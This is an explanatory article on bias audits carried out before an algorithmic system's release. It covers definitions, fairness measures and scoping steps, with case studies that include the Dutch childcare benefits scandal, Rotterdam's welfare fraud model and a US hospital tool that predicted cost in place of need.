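# Bias audits before release that involve outside experts and affected communities

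## What a bias audit before release is

A bias audit is a structured check of whether an AI system's outputs or errors put some groups of people at a disadvantage, judged against criteria stated in advance. For example, auditors of a system that ranks job applicants or selects benefit claims for investigation might compare how it treats women and men, or citizens and migrants, and ask whether any gap would do harm. A pre-release audit takes place before the system affects real decisions about people at full scale, while its makers can still change or drop it.

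Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) note in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* that the word "audit" has come to cover almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), who reviewed 341 academic audit studies in *AI auditing*, define it more narrowly as an independent assessment of an identified target, against stated expectations, with the aim of holding someone to account. This definition excludes research that trains a made-up model to illustrate a point about fairness, because there is no real target, and studies of fairness in the abstract, because there is nobody to hold to account. It also excludes a team checking its own product, because the team isn't independent, though colleagues elsewhere in the same company can count as auditors if they are separate enough from the builders. *Impact Matters!* (2026), which sets out a method for auditing AI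 projects, adopts the definition unchanged.

Some definitions of an audit leave out independence. *Auditing AI* (2026), an open-access book by researchers connected to Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, defines an audit as "a rigorous and systematic evaluation of the core claims, expectations, or standards" that pertain to a system. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, quotes that definition but still treats independence as the main issue, and suggests using "evaluation" or "assurance" instead when a product team does the checking.

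Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) describes a bias audit as a test of one specific hypothesis, such as that a system's decisions differ by race. It contrasts this with a regulatory inspection, which covers a whole system and the organisation around it. If a bias audit finds no difference in how a system treats women and men, the system could still discriminate in other ways.

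Developers also run general evaluations of their models, which can closely resemble bias audits. They may show, for example, that speech recognition makes more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI*, place such findings at the "model level" and call them only a preliminary look at bias. The harm occurs at the "system level", for example when a court puts the faulty transcript into its official record. A bias audit in the sense used here must therefore cover more than the model, unlike a general evaluation, and examine the institution, population, decision, staff and consequences that will surround the system. This is necessary because, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a system that shows no discrimination in the laboratory may still produce it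 once people use it in a particular setting.

Geiger, Tandon and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Making Algorithms Public*, using a joke borrowed from statistics teachers. It is hard to make a biased coin, so when tosses are biased, the fault usually lies with the person tossing. An auditor who examines only the coin will miss a problem that watching the toss might reveal. In either case, the auditor cannot use statistics to settle whether a coin toss was a fair way to decide the matter in the first place.

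That last kind of doubt belongs more to an impact assessment, which covers how a system might affect people's health, community, property and rights. The Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK distinguish a risk assessment, which an organisation carries out before use, from an impact evaluation, which measures effects on a population afterwards. An organisation can write a risk assessment without ever running the system. Auditors then measure whether a harm named in the assessment occurs, and to whom. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) treats the social impact assessment as one document within a larger audit.

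### Where the practice comes from

Bias audits grew out of research on racial discrimination in the United States, and the people affected did much of the early work. Vecchione and colleagues recount that in the 1940s and 1950s, community groups ran "self-surveys" of race relations, in which residents trained by researchers collected the data. The groups had no civil rights statutes to enforce, so they relied mainly on information to persuade people. By the 1970s, the federal housing department was sponsoring large audits with local groups. Testers of different races, with similar incomes and the same script, asked about the same kinds of homes. Landlords turned the Black testers away more often and quoted them higher rents.

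Social scientists then stopped involving communities, because partnerships took a lot of resources and did little for an academic career, and because the field came to expect more statistical control than live testers could give. They moved to correspondence studies, in which a few researchers send out invented applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name. One well-known study answered more than 1,300 job advertisements with four résumés each. Researchers gained control but saw less of the hiring process. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of over 100 audit studies of hiring, of which only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, although a good deal of further discrimination happened after the invitation to interview.

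Outsiders carried out the early audits of software. In an interview for Penn Engineering's *Opening AI's Black Box* (2026), Danaé Metaxa, who co-wrote *Auditing AI*, describes an early example in which rival airlines gathered evidence that American Airlines' booking system favoured the airline's own flights. The best-known later audits are the 2016 examination of a tool for predicting reoffending, by journalists at ProPublica, and the 2018 test of commercial face analysis, by the researchers Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. All of these systems were already in use when they were audited. In 2020 the Ada Lovelace Institute and DataKind UK still listed the bias audit as taking place after deployment.

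That same year Raji and colleagues, a team largely from Google, proposed the internal audit, in which a dedicated group of employees examines a system before launch and can recommend abandoning it. Such a group sees training data and intermediate versions of the model, which outsiders rarely do. But its members still work for the company whose system they audit. Raji and colleagues also point out that developers build assumptions into a system without being aware of them. They therefore call it "essential" to include independent experts and marginalised groups in the ethical review. An audit before release with outside participants tries to combine the insiders' access and early start with knowledge they lack.

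### Who the outsiders are

An independent auditor examines a system but neither built it nor answers to those who did. The auditor can check the developers' claims with tests that the developers did not design. Researchers label auditors inconsistently. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) call a firm that the company hires an "external" auditor, while Birhane and colleagues classify the same firm as "internal" because it has a contract. Readers can therefore infer little about an auditor's independence from the label alone.

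Practitioners are people who do the work in which the system will be used, such as caseworkers, nurses, teachers or recruiters. They can know how their colleagues will handle its output, including when they will ignore it. Vecchione and colleagues argue that audits should test systems under actual rather than optimal conditions of use. They cite evidence that judges follow the recommendations of risk-scoring tools inconsistently, which may bring back biases that a test of the tool alone would miss.

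Affected people are those the system makes decisions or statements about, whether or not they use it. They can know what harm a wrong decision does and where the data misdescribe their lives. *All Eyes on the Ranker* (2026), a study of search results, presents this knowledge and lived experience as the way to move beyond audits that only check minimal requirements. Taking part doesn't always require technical skill. Birhane and colleagues mention one audit of child welfare algorithms that consisted of workshops with front-line staff and with families.

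Outsiders can probably contribute most at the very start, when someone has to decide what to look for. Birhane and colleagues call this step harms discovery. According to *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026), the audit literature describes discovery as underserved. Prominent audits concentrate on settings such as hiring and child protection, and established measures focus on numerical differences. The same study asks people what they care about rather than assuming that the size of a numerical gap reflects it. The case for involving outsiders so far rests on what they are well placed to know. Whether involving them changes what an audit finds is a harder, empirical question.

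### When an audit can happen

An audit can begin before anyone decides to build or buy the system. There may be nothing to test yet, so participants examine the system's purpose, its likely failures and the record of similar tools. The idea is also easiest to drop at this stage. Buyers have some leverage then, and Metaxa suggests they ask for an audit as a condition of signing the contract.

Auditors can run a trained model on past cases whose outcomes they know. Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018) built *Aequitas*, an open-source toolkit for such audits. They recommend that data scientists audit while choosing between candidate models, and that the client audit again before accepting one.

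Past cases may not resemble present ones, however. A shadow test addresses this by running the system on real, current cases without letting its output affect anyone. In medicine this is called silent evaluation, which *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines as testing in the intended clinical setting without affecting patient care or operations. According to *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research*, the advantage is that the data reflect the site's actual mix of cases and working routines. The guide assigns bias checks across subgroups to this stage. The method has spread beyond hospitals. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a shadow test that precedes a planned randomised trial of a system for allocating rental assistance. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in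 medicine* (2026) reports that the medical review found no clear guidelines and huge variation in how people run such trials.

A shadow test cannot show what staff do with the output, because they do not act on it. An organisation needs a live trial to find out. This is the last stage before release, and it involves limited use on real cases, with consequences for real people and conditions for stopping. After release, auditors can examine what the system has done, and Saleiro and colleagues advise repeating the audit periodically because a model's fairness can decay.

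Outsiders do not have equal access to all of these points. Anyone with an account can probe a public chatbot, but Diakopoulos notes that before release, external auditors get access only if the organisation invites them or a law requires it.

### The table of right and wrong flags

Many of the measurements in a bias audit start from a small table called a confusion matrix. Suppose a benefits office wants a system to flag applications for investigation, and auditors test it on 100 applications from each of two groups. Each application falls into one of four boxes, depending on whether the system flagged it and whether it needed investigating.

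| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong flags | 10 | 10 |
| Missed cases | 10 | 5 |
| Correctly left alone | 60 | 75 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

These counts give four basic measures. The formulas come from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the methodology of an investigation by the European newsroom Lighthouse Reports. Lighthouse Reports calls equality on the first measure "statistical parity".

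| Measure | What it divides | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | all flags, by everyone in the group | 30/100 = 30% | 20/100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | wrong flags, by everyone who needed no investigation | 10/70 = 14.3% | 10/85 = 11.8% |
| False discovery rate | wrong flags, by all flags | 10/30 = 33.3% | 10/20 = 50% |
| False positive share | wrong flags, by everyone in the group | 10/100 = 10% | 10/100 = 10% |

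Each group has ten wrong flags, and the last three measures differ only in what they divide those ten by. The false positive share is the same for both groups. Group A fares worse on the selection rate and on the false positive rate, which is the risk of investigation for an applicant with nothing wrong in the file (14.3% in group A and 11.8% in group B). Group B fares worse on the false discovery rate, because half of its flags are wrong, compared with a third in group A. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could truthfully describe the system as fair, biased against A or biased against B, depending on the measure chosen.

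Thirty people in group A needed investigation and only 15 in group B. While that difference lasts, no system that makes any wrong flags can be equal on all four measures, so better engineering would not remove the need to choose between them. Lighthouse Reports calls that choice a question of values and context. The context includes how a flag affects people. Saleiro and colleagues advise focusing on wrong flags when the consequence can hurt people, and on missed cases when it mostly helps them. If a flag in this example brought rent support instead of an investigator, the audit should compare false negative rates, the missed cases as a share of everyone who needed a flag. That rate is one third in both groups (10 of 30 in group A and 5 of 15 in group B).

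Filling in the table is harder than doing the arithmetic. Someone has to judge whether each flag was right, and the two lower boxes require judging people the system never flagged, whose files an office would not ordinarily open. Often that judgment is a caseworker's opinion. Lighthouse Reports warns that caseworkers may be quicker to label a foreigner's application suspicious than a citizen's. Where they are, some wrong flags on foreigners' applications are counted as correct.

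## Why an audit after harm comes too late

In 2013 the Dutch tax authorities began using a risk classification model to estimate how likely an application for childcare benefit was to contain errors. It approved low-risk applications automatically and sent high-risk ones to a civil servant. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes what happened to a family with a high score. Payments stopped at once. The civil servant handling the file could not see the reasons for the score, and could label the parents as fraudsters however small the error. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the authorities to reclaim everything they had paid, which could easily come to tens of thousands of euros. If parents with the fraud label owed more than €3,000, the authorities presumed intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let them repay in instalments.

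Over six years, Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

An early audit could have found one problem just from the model's list of inputs, which included "Dutch citizenship: yes/no". Running the model on past applications would have shown how unevenly it selected people. Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, reports that the odds of selection were 8.39 times as high for people of foreign descent as for others in 2014, and still 5.74 times as high in 2018. If the model selected 2 in every 100 parents of Dutch descent, an odds ratio of 8.39 would mean it selected about 15 in every 100 parents of foreign descent. A few hundred past applications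 from each group would have been enough to reveal a gap that large. The gap doesn't show how many selections were mistaken, but it would have given an auditor good reason to examine the files.

Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal, and also blames harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless recovery of money. An auditor who examined only the software would have missed the €3,000 rule, which made a wrong flag far more damaging.

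### Compensation years later

The harm has proved slow and expensive to repair. The Dutch finance ministry's progress report on redress, *Voortgangsrapportage Hersteloperatie Toeslagen* (2026), shows that 69,577 parents had applied by the end of 2025. The state had recognised 43,753 of them as victims, with an average award of about €40,400. A separate scheme for their children listed 122,715 names. The redress agency employed the equivalent of 1,889 full-time staff, and the operation had a budget of €11.3 billion. By October 2026 the total was on course to reach €12 billion, according to NPO Radio 1's *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*.

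By the time money could clear their debts, some families had lost their homes and some couples had divorced. The ministry's scheme for bereaved relatives covers 541 affected parents who have died. Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026) point out in their parliamentary questions, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, that in November 2026 a court in The Hague published a ruling holding the state liable for harm to the children of one affected parent. The court published this ruling thirteen years after the model came into use.

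In an audit before release, the organisation also has to produce the evidence itself. Once the system is in use, much of that work falls to the people it has harmed. Amnesty International found that when Dutch parents asked which information was wrong or missing, the authorities often didn't answer, so for years the parents had no real chance of proving their innocence.

Parents whose losses from the benefits affair exceed the standard amounts can ask for an individual calculation, according to Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026), a letter to parliament from the state secretary in charge of redress. They must then make it plausible that the affair caused the loss and show how large it was, which may be hard for a parent who lost a job or a house ten years ago. The same letter estimates that the queue for the previous damages procedure would have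 taken another ten to twenty years to clear.

Late redress is inaccurate as well as slow. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The state secretary rejects the report and says that only a complete reassessment of the parents could settle the matter, but she refuses to carry one out. In its first check, the agency also missed about 14,740 parents whom it later recognised as victims after a fuller assessment.

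The Pulitzer Center lists Michigan among the states that used algorithms in public benefits, and reports that the state falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. Before release, auditors could have run the system on closed cases and counted the false accusations. The total isn't broken down by group, so it is evidence of error rather than of bias. If the system falsely accused every group at the same rate, an auditor who only compared groups could have passed it.

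### Flags that nobody can see

The people affected by a biased model usually can't raise the alarm, which makes it harder to rely on later correction. From 2018, Rotterdam used a model to score welfare recipients for risk of fraud and investigated roughly the top 10%. According to Global Voices' *Undertones*, recipients would not know that they had been flagged or why. Even someone who guessed would see only their own case, while this kind of bias appears in a comparison of many. For example, a young mother who receives a summons cannot find out how often the city summons older men.

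The organisation that holds the data can make that comparison but may never do so. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. France's social security agency, CNAF, confirmed to the newsroom that it had never audited its own model for bias. By 2025 campaigners were taking CNAF to court over an algorithm they claim discriminates against people with low incomes and people with disabilities. An audit before release could have compared selection rates for those groups, if CNAF's files identified them, though what it would have found is still in dispute.

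### Old decisions as training data

Developers usually train a fraud model on past investigations, which depend on whom officials chose to investigate. Suppose two groups have 1,000 claimants each, and 5% of claims in each group contain errors. Caseworkers check 200 claims in group A and 40 in group B, so they find ten errors in A and two in B. If the developers treat every unchecked claim as correct, the data make group A look five times as risky. The office then follows the model and checks five claims in A for every one in B, and next year's records seem to confirm the pattern.

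Developers can avoid this mistake by training only on claims that someone has checked. But the model will still learn any bias in how caseworkers judge what counts as an error. Rotterdam trained its model on known fraud cases. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that it is unclear how far such a model describes fraudsters in general and how far it describes the people investigators used to suspect.

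The Dutch childcare model was also self-learning, meaning it adjusted itself as new cases came in. After several rounds of adjustment, an auditor can no longer easily separate the original bias from its effects on the data. Before release, the auditor can still ask where the labels came from and have caseworkers check a random sample of claims for comparison.

Dutch police made one correction before the 2017 national launch of a system that predicts where crime will occur. They removed the percentage of residents with a non-Western migration background, which they had used as an input during testing. Van Schie and colleagues object that the system still relies on past crime reports, which also carry human biases. Fixing that would mean replacing the data, which is much harder than deleting an input.

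### Money already spent

The evidence that contracts and sunk costs keep biased systems in use is more limited, but suggestive. Rotterdam hired the consulting firm Accenture to build its model. Journalists who read the city's internal documents judged the model's accuracy "little better than random sampling", yet it stayed in use for about three years. Van Schie and colleagues conclude that poor accuracy does not seem to stop a system from being adopted once it is nearly finished, though they call for more research into why.

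In the childcare case, the tax authorities had to recover enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover the cost of their new detection methods. Amnesty International calls this a perverse incentive to seize funds whether or not the accusations were accurate. But governments do sometimes abandon a system they have already spent money on. Amsterdam dropped its own welfare model, Smart Check, after spending about €500,000.

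### What the variables gave away in Rotterdam

Van Schie and colleagues argue that Rotterdam could have identified the biases before it used the model. Their method requires no outcome data. They interpret the model's variables, which an alderman listed in a 2021 letter, in light of the history of Dutch welfare policy, in which single mothers and migrants had long attracted suspicion. Some of the model's 315 variables appear below, with their importance scaled so that age, the most important, scores 100.

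| Variable | Relative importance | Removed in 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Age | 100.00 | no |
| Days since the city imposed a language requirement | 15.15 | yes |
| Days exempt from job applications for medical reasons | 13.82 | yes |
| Length of current relationship | 12.44 | no |
| Mother's age at first childbirth | 11.17 | no |
| Number of children | 10.85 | no |
| Being a woman | 9.90 | yes |
| Spoken Dutch | 3.84 | yes |

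Almost none of the variables has a direct causal link to fraud. According to the paper, they include nothing about how much welfare a person received or whether the person met the conditions for it, though one might expect a fraud model to start with this information. The paper says the list describes a familiar suspect, a woman with a migration background who had children young and has more of them than average. Lighthouse Reports had tested the model and similarly found that a non-Dutch mother short of money was among the highest-risk profiles.

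The table also shows how a partial correction can fail. In 2021 the city removed the variable for being a woman but kept age at first childbirth, which applies only to mothers.

The argument is weaker because the people making it already knew what Lighthouse Reports had found. An importance score doesn't show whether a variable raises or lowers someone's risk, so an auditor can use the list to choose what to test but not to predict the result. Experts can also overlook things. In July 2020 Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, found that the childcare model's use of nationality was discriminatory. The government didn't tell the authority about a second indicator until April 2022, according to a letter in Officiële bekendmakingen, the state's official publications. This was the "age" of a person's citizen service number, a proxy that an outsider could easily overlook.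 Migrants typically receive the number later in life than people born in the country. An analysis that same month found that this indicator also had a discriminatory effect, according to Eerste Kamer (2024), a Dutch senate document.

### The case against relying on early audits

Van Schie and colleagues concede that quantified audits are often hard to perform before a system is in use. Most measures in a bias audit depend on knowing which flags were right, and before release nobody has acted on a flag. Past cases are an imperfect substitute. In Amsterdam's training data, more than half of the cases counted as worth investigating, while caseworkers flagged only about 7% of actual beneficiaries.

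The system can change too, as populations do. According to a government letter on 1848.nl, a site that collects Dutch parliamentary documents, the weights of the childcare model's indicators kept changing between 2013 and 2019. A model that passed an audit in 2013 would therefore have differed from the one in use three years later. The data protection authority found that the model used nationality as an indicator from at least March 2016 to October 2018. If nationality was added after launch, an audit at launch would have missed it, although Equinet's figures suggest that the auditor would still have found a large disparity.

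Civil servants decided which parents to call fraudsters, and no test of the software could have predicted how they would do it. According to Equinet's figures for 2014, the odds of being labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence were 6.99 times as high for people of foreign descent.

A passed audit may even do harm if it leads people to stop looking for bias. Several bodies, including the consulting firm Deloitte, approved Amsterdam's model before a live pilot in which it showed new biases. Officials who can point to a favourable report may find it easier to dismiss a complaint, even though the report will usually cover only the groups and measures the auditors chose.

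Later audits avoid several of these problems because they can use records of what happened. They have also had results. Rotterdam ended its risk scoring after outside scrutiny. The data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million, partly over the nationality indicator. Van Schie and colleagues list eight discriminatory systems in Dutch government, and seven of them have an end date. One, a map of neighbourhood "liveability" that used residents' migration backgrounds, continues in a version without those inputs.

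But those seven systems ran for between three and fifteen years, with a median of seven. One of them scored students for grant and loan fraud from 2011 to 2023. In 2023, a group of lawyers reported that 97% of 397 clients accused of fraud had a migration background. Late audits also depend on access that outsiders struggle to get. Lighthouse Reports spent over a year obtaining comparable material in some of its investigations, and Global Voices reports that Rotterdam handed over its training data by accident.

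### Testing in stages

The usual reply to the objections is to audit at every stage, from past cases and a shadow test to a live trial with conditions for stopping, and to keep monitoring after release. Amnesty International similarly asks for a binding human rights assessment during design, development, use and evaluation. It would also ban self-learning algorithms in public decisions with legal effect, which would at least keep the system in use the same as the one auditors examined.

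Staging answers the objection about missing outcomes reasonably well. In a shadow test, investigators can check flagged cases without consequences for anyone, and a live trial shows how staff respond while few people are at risk. Staging works less well for rare harms and small groups, because a short trial may include too few cases to reveal a difference. Monitoring will catch some of what the trial misses, but it is an audit after release, so people will already have suffered the harms it finds. Staging helps with false assurance only if everyone treats each pass as permission for the next stage and nothing more.

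The objections are therefore a good reason to keep auditing after an early audit, but not to skip the early one. In the childcare and Rotterdam cases, auditors could have found warning signs with a list of variables and some old files. We can only guess how much harm this would have prevented, because someone would also have had to act on the findings. In 2016 and 2017, four Dutch advisory bodies warned that the design of the benefits system could quickly get people into serious financial trouble. Those responsible took years to acknowledge the scale of the scandal, and they might have responded the same way to an early auditor with no power to halt the model.

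## Deciding what the audit must cover

To know what to look for, auditors need to write down the audit's scope before they run any tests, ideally with people who know the place where the system will be used. The table lists what to settle, in order, with example entries that a benefits office might write for a system that flags applications for investigation.

| Step | What to settle | Example entry |
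|---|---|---|
| 1 | The decision, the action after a flag, who takes it, and what a wrong result costs the person | A caseworker asks for bank statements and holds the payment for up to six weeks; a wrongly flagged family may fall behind on rent |
| 2 | Whether to automate the task at all | Compare with a clearer form and with random checks |
| 3 | Whether the target matches what the institution cares about | The office cares about fraud, but the system predicts any error in a claim |
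| 4 | How people made the labels | Caseworkers judged only the claims they chose to check |
| 5 | Whether the training population resembles the one at the place of use | The data come mostly from single people, but families will apply too |
| 6 | Which groups to compare | Women, migrants, disabled people, parents, and combinations such as migrant mothers |
| 7 | Which inputs are proxies | Postcode and the language of the form |
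| 8 | How the existing human process treats the same groups | Whom caseworkers select today |
| 9 | Criteria to pass, fix or stop | Written and dated before the first test |

The order matters because an early mistake can make the later results meaningless. If the system is designed to predict the wrong thing, for example, a careful comparison of groups may show only that it predicts that thing equally well for everyone.

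The first row needs plenty of detail, since the harm usually comes from the action that follows a flag. A request for one more document is a nuisance, but someone whose payment is frozen can lose their home. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, add that a system can cut an office's costs by moving work onto applicants, who must then gather documents, wait and appeal. They want auditors to count this burden as part of the system's performance. Caseworkers and claimants can probably describe it better than developers, who may never see what happens after a flag.

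### Whether to automate at all

The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Leaders Can Put People First in AI Decision-Making* (2026), a memo to US state governments, warns that too many leaders plan how to use AI before deciding whether a system is appropriate. An auditor can ask what problem the institution wants to solve, what else it considered, and what would happen if it did nothing. If claims contain many errors because the form is confusing, a clearer form may help more than a model that finds the errors. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) proposes that teams discuss such questions and record their answers when deciding whether to build anything.

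*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (2024), a study of AI in policing, argues that community members without technical training can identify ethical problems before anyone builds a system. Teams often leave affected people out when deciding what an audit must cover because they assume that people without this training have little to offer. The study's evidence is mostly what participants and officials said, so it can't show how much an audit changes when residents take part.

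### A wrong target: cost instead of need

The best-known example of a wrong target comes from American hospitals. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial tool that health systems use to choose patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of risk and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

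The programme was meant for people with complex health needs, but the tool predicted the cost of each patient's care. Cost is related to need because sick people generally need more treatment, but Black patients generated about $1,800 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. The paper suggests possible reasons, including poverty, difficulty reaching care, mistrust and discrimination by doctors.

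As a result, a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. At the 97th percentile of the score, the Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and the White patients had 3.8. To estimate the effect on selection, the researchers took a White patient just above the threshold and a Black patient just below it, and swapped the two if the Black patient was sicker. They repeated this until the patients at the threshold were equally sick. This raised the Black share of patients selected for extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%.

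The 46.5% is a benchmark, not a forecast, because the swaps used each patient's race and actual health, which a model would not have in advance. The researchers also trained three new models that differed only in their target. The table describes each model's highest-risk group, the top 3% of patients.

| Target | Black patients in the group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
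|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients but captured somewhat less of the total cost.

An auditor who checked the original tool's accuracy by race would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. Consistent accuracy can still hide unequal treatment, as a hypothetical pair of women with the same four illnesses shows. One sees specialists regularly and costs her insurer $10,000 a year, while the other has no car, misses appointments and costs $8,200. A model that predicted both costs exactly would still rank the second woman lower. Better accuracy wouldn't help her, because the problem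 is that the model predicts cost. Removing race from the inputs wouldn't help either, and the tool already excluded it.

Local staff and patients could have spotted the problem. Nurses and family doctors meet patients who put off treatment, and patients know which appointments they missed and why. Researchers had known for at least two decades that American health care spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Any of them might have objected if asked whether cost was a fair measure of need.

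That is a guess, since nobody seems to have asked. Independent researchers, some of them based at Boston hospitals, found the fault when the tool was already in wide use. They had access to the tool's inputs, its scores and the patients' health records. The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. It then worked with the researchers on a new target that combined health with cost, which reduced the measured bias by 84%.

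### Writing down the ideal target

In *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, a later guide for health organisations, Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) call a wrong target the most common cause of bias they have found. No automatic check can reveal it, because someone first has to say what the institution cares about. They recommend writing this "ideal target" next to the quantity the system actually predicts.

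| Tool | Ideal target | Actual target | Why groups may differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic scheduling | Patients who choose not to come | Any missed appointment | Some patients face more barriers to attending |
| Preventive care | New disease | A diagnosis code in a transaction with an insurer | Coding varies with the doctor and the patient's insurance |
| Discharge planning | Ability to live at home without help | Physical mobility | Poor mobility affects people on low incomes more |
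| Emergency triage | Conditions that need immediate attention | A nurse's judgment and expected use of resources | Use of resources varies with race and insurance |

For emergency triage, the team asked emergency doctors and experienced nurses to list the conditions they wouldn't want to miss. Physicians and data scientists then translated the list into diagnoses and test results available in the hospital's records. Judged against this list, the existing tool caught critical conditions much more reliably in White patients than in Black patients. The team concentrated on missed cases because a false alarm leads only to a quick assessment. The practitioners clearly changed what this audit measured, but nobody can tell how much they changed the result without a second audit that didn't use their list.

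Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, reports that the UK's Department for Work and Pensions used any inaccuracy in a claim as its measure of fraud, which counts honest mistakes as fraud. Investigations later found that the department's algorithm made more errors for some groups than for others, including by age and disability. A claimant whose disability makes the form hard to complete might therefore look like a fraudster.

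Coston also proposes a test that auditors can run before release. The auditor names acceptable outcomes, such as law school grades and passing the bar exam, and a forbidden one, such as race. A model passes if it predicts the acceptable outcomes clearly better than the forbidden one. In data on law school applicants, a standard model passed for gender but not for race, and even a model trained to hide race failed for race. A failure is inconclusive because a small sample can also cause it, and 93% of these applicants were white. The test also depends on the auditor naming the right outcomes, since one who listed cost as an acceptable measure of health need might have passed the hospital tool.

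### Labels, populations and groups

Even when the target is right, someone has to record it for each past case, and any errors enter the training data. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) distinguishes targets that nobody can observe, such as true criminal behaviour, from those that are hard to collect, such as a detailed assessment of someone's health needs. An auditor can ask a hospital to assess a sample of patients this way. For crime, the auditor can only check whether the results hold under different assumptions about how arrests relate to offences.

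Affected people can sometimes supply better labels than experts. Radiologists grade knee arthritis from X-rays, but according to Obermeyer and colleagues' playbook, they miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes a model trained instead on the pain that patients reported, using data from 2,877 people. *Assessing Pain Research* reports that this approach accounted for five times as much of the racial disparities in pain as before. The X-rays therefore contained signs of pain that the standard grades left out.

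Auditors then compare the people in the training data with the people where the system will be used. The playbook recommends checking each group's share of both populations and how each dataset defines the group, since two hospitals may record ethnicity differently. One of its examples is the pulse oximeter, which estimates blood oxygen from light passing through the skin. The device performed poorly on Black patients, probably because its makers developed it mainly with data from White patients. Buyers often can't see a supplier's training data, so *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that public bodies require enough documentation and data for an independent assessment before deployment.

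The law provides a minimum list of groups to compare. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook for British civil servants, lists the characteristics that the UK's Equality Act protects: age, disability, sex, race, religion or belief, sexual orientation, gender reassignment, marriage or civil partnership, and pregnancy or maternity. Being a parent is not on the list, although Rotterdam's model gave weight to how many children a person had. The playbook suggests adding groups such as rural patients and people who speak another language, and asking a range of people which groups they suspect the system will treat badly.

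An audit needs to compare combined groups, such as migrant women, as well as women and migrants overall. Suppose a system flags 30% of migrant women, 10% of migrant men, 10% of citizen women and 30% of citizen men, with 100 people in each group. Comparing by sex or by migration status alone shows no disparity, because the system flags 20% of women, men, migrants and citizens. Yet it flags migrant women three times as often as migrant men. If the records don't include race, auditors can estimate it from surnames and addresses, which is useful for comparing groups but much less reliable for classifying individuals.

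Once auditors have settled which groups to consider, they can look for proxies. A neutral-looking input can produce what Leslie and colleagues call indirect discrimination, in which a rule that applies to everyone puts a protected group at a disadvantage. In 1977 the US Supreme Court ruled against a prison system that set a minimum height and weight for new staff. The system used size as a proxy for the strength the job required, and this put women at a disadvantage.

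Obermeyer and colleagues advise auditors to worry more about the target, which is what the model is trained to predict, than about inputs such as race or postcode. These inputs may help a model with the right target recognise need, and removing them won't fix a wrong target. This advice makes most sense when the model flags people for help. If it flags them as suspicious instead, using such an input may itself be unlawful, as the Dutch data protection authority found with nationality in the childcare model.

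### The human baseline and the pass mark

A system that treats groups unequally may still be fairer than the people who make the decisions now. Auditors can only find out by measuring the existing process in the same way, and they should do so before staff have seen any of the system's output. In the hospital study, doctors had the final say on enrolment, and 19.2% of the patients in the programme were Black. Picking patients at random within each band of scores would have produced 18.3%, so the doctors corrected very little of the tool's bias. But they were already working with its recommendations, so the figure can't show whom they would have chosen without it.

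The last step is to agree in writing, before anyone sees the results, which results would let the system pass, which would send it back for repair and which would end the project. The benefits office might decide that the system passes if the false positive rates of any two groups differ by less than two percentage points. Otherwise it would go back to the developers, and the project would end if the gap was still too large after two attempts at repair or if nobody could check the labels. Agreeing on this beforehand matters because people who have already seen the results can usually find a reason to accept a gap of three points.

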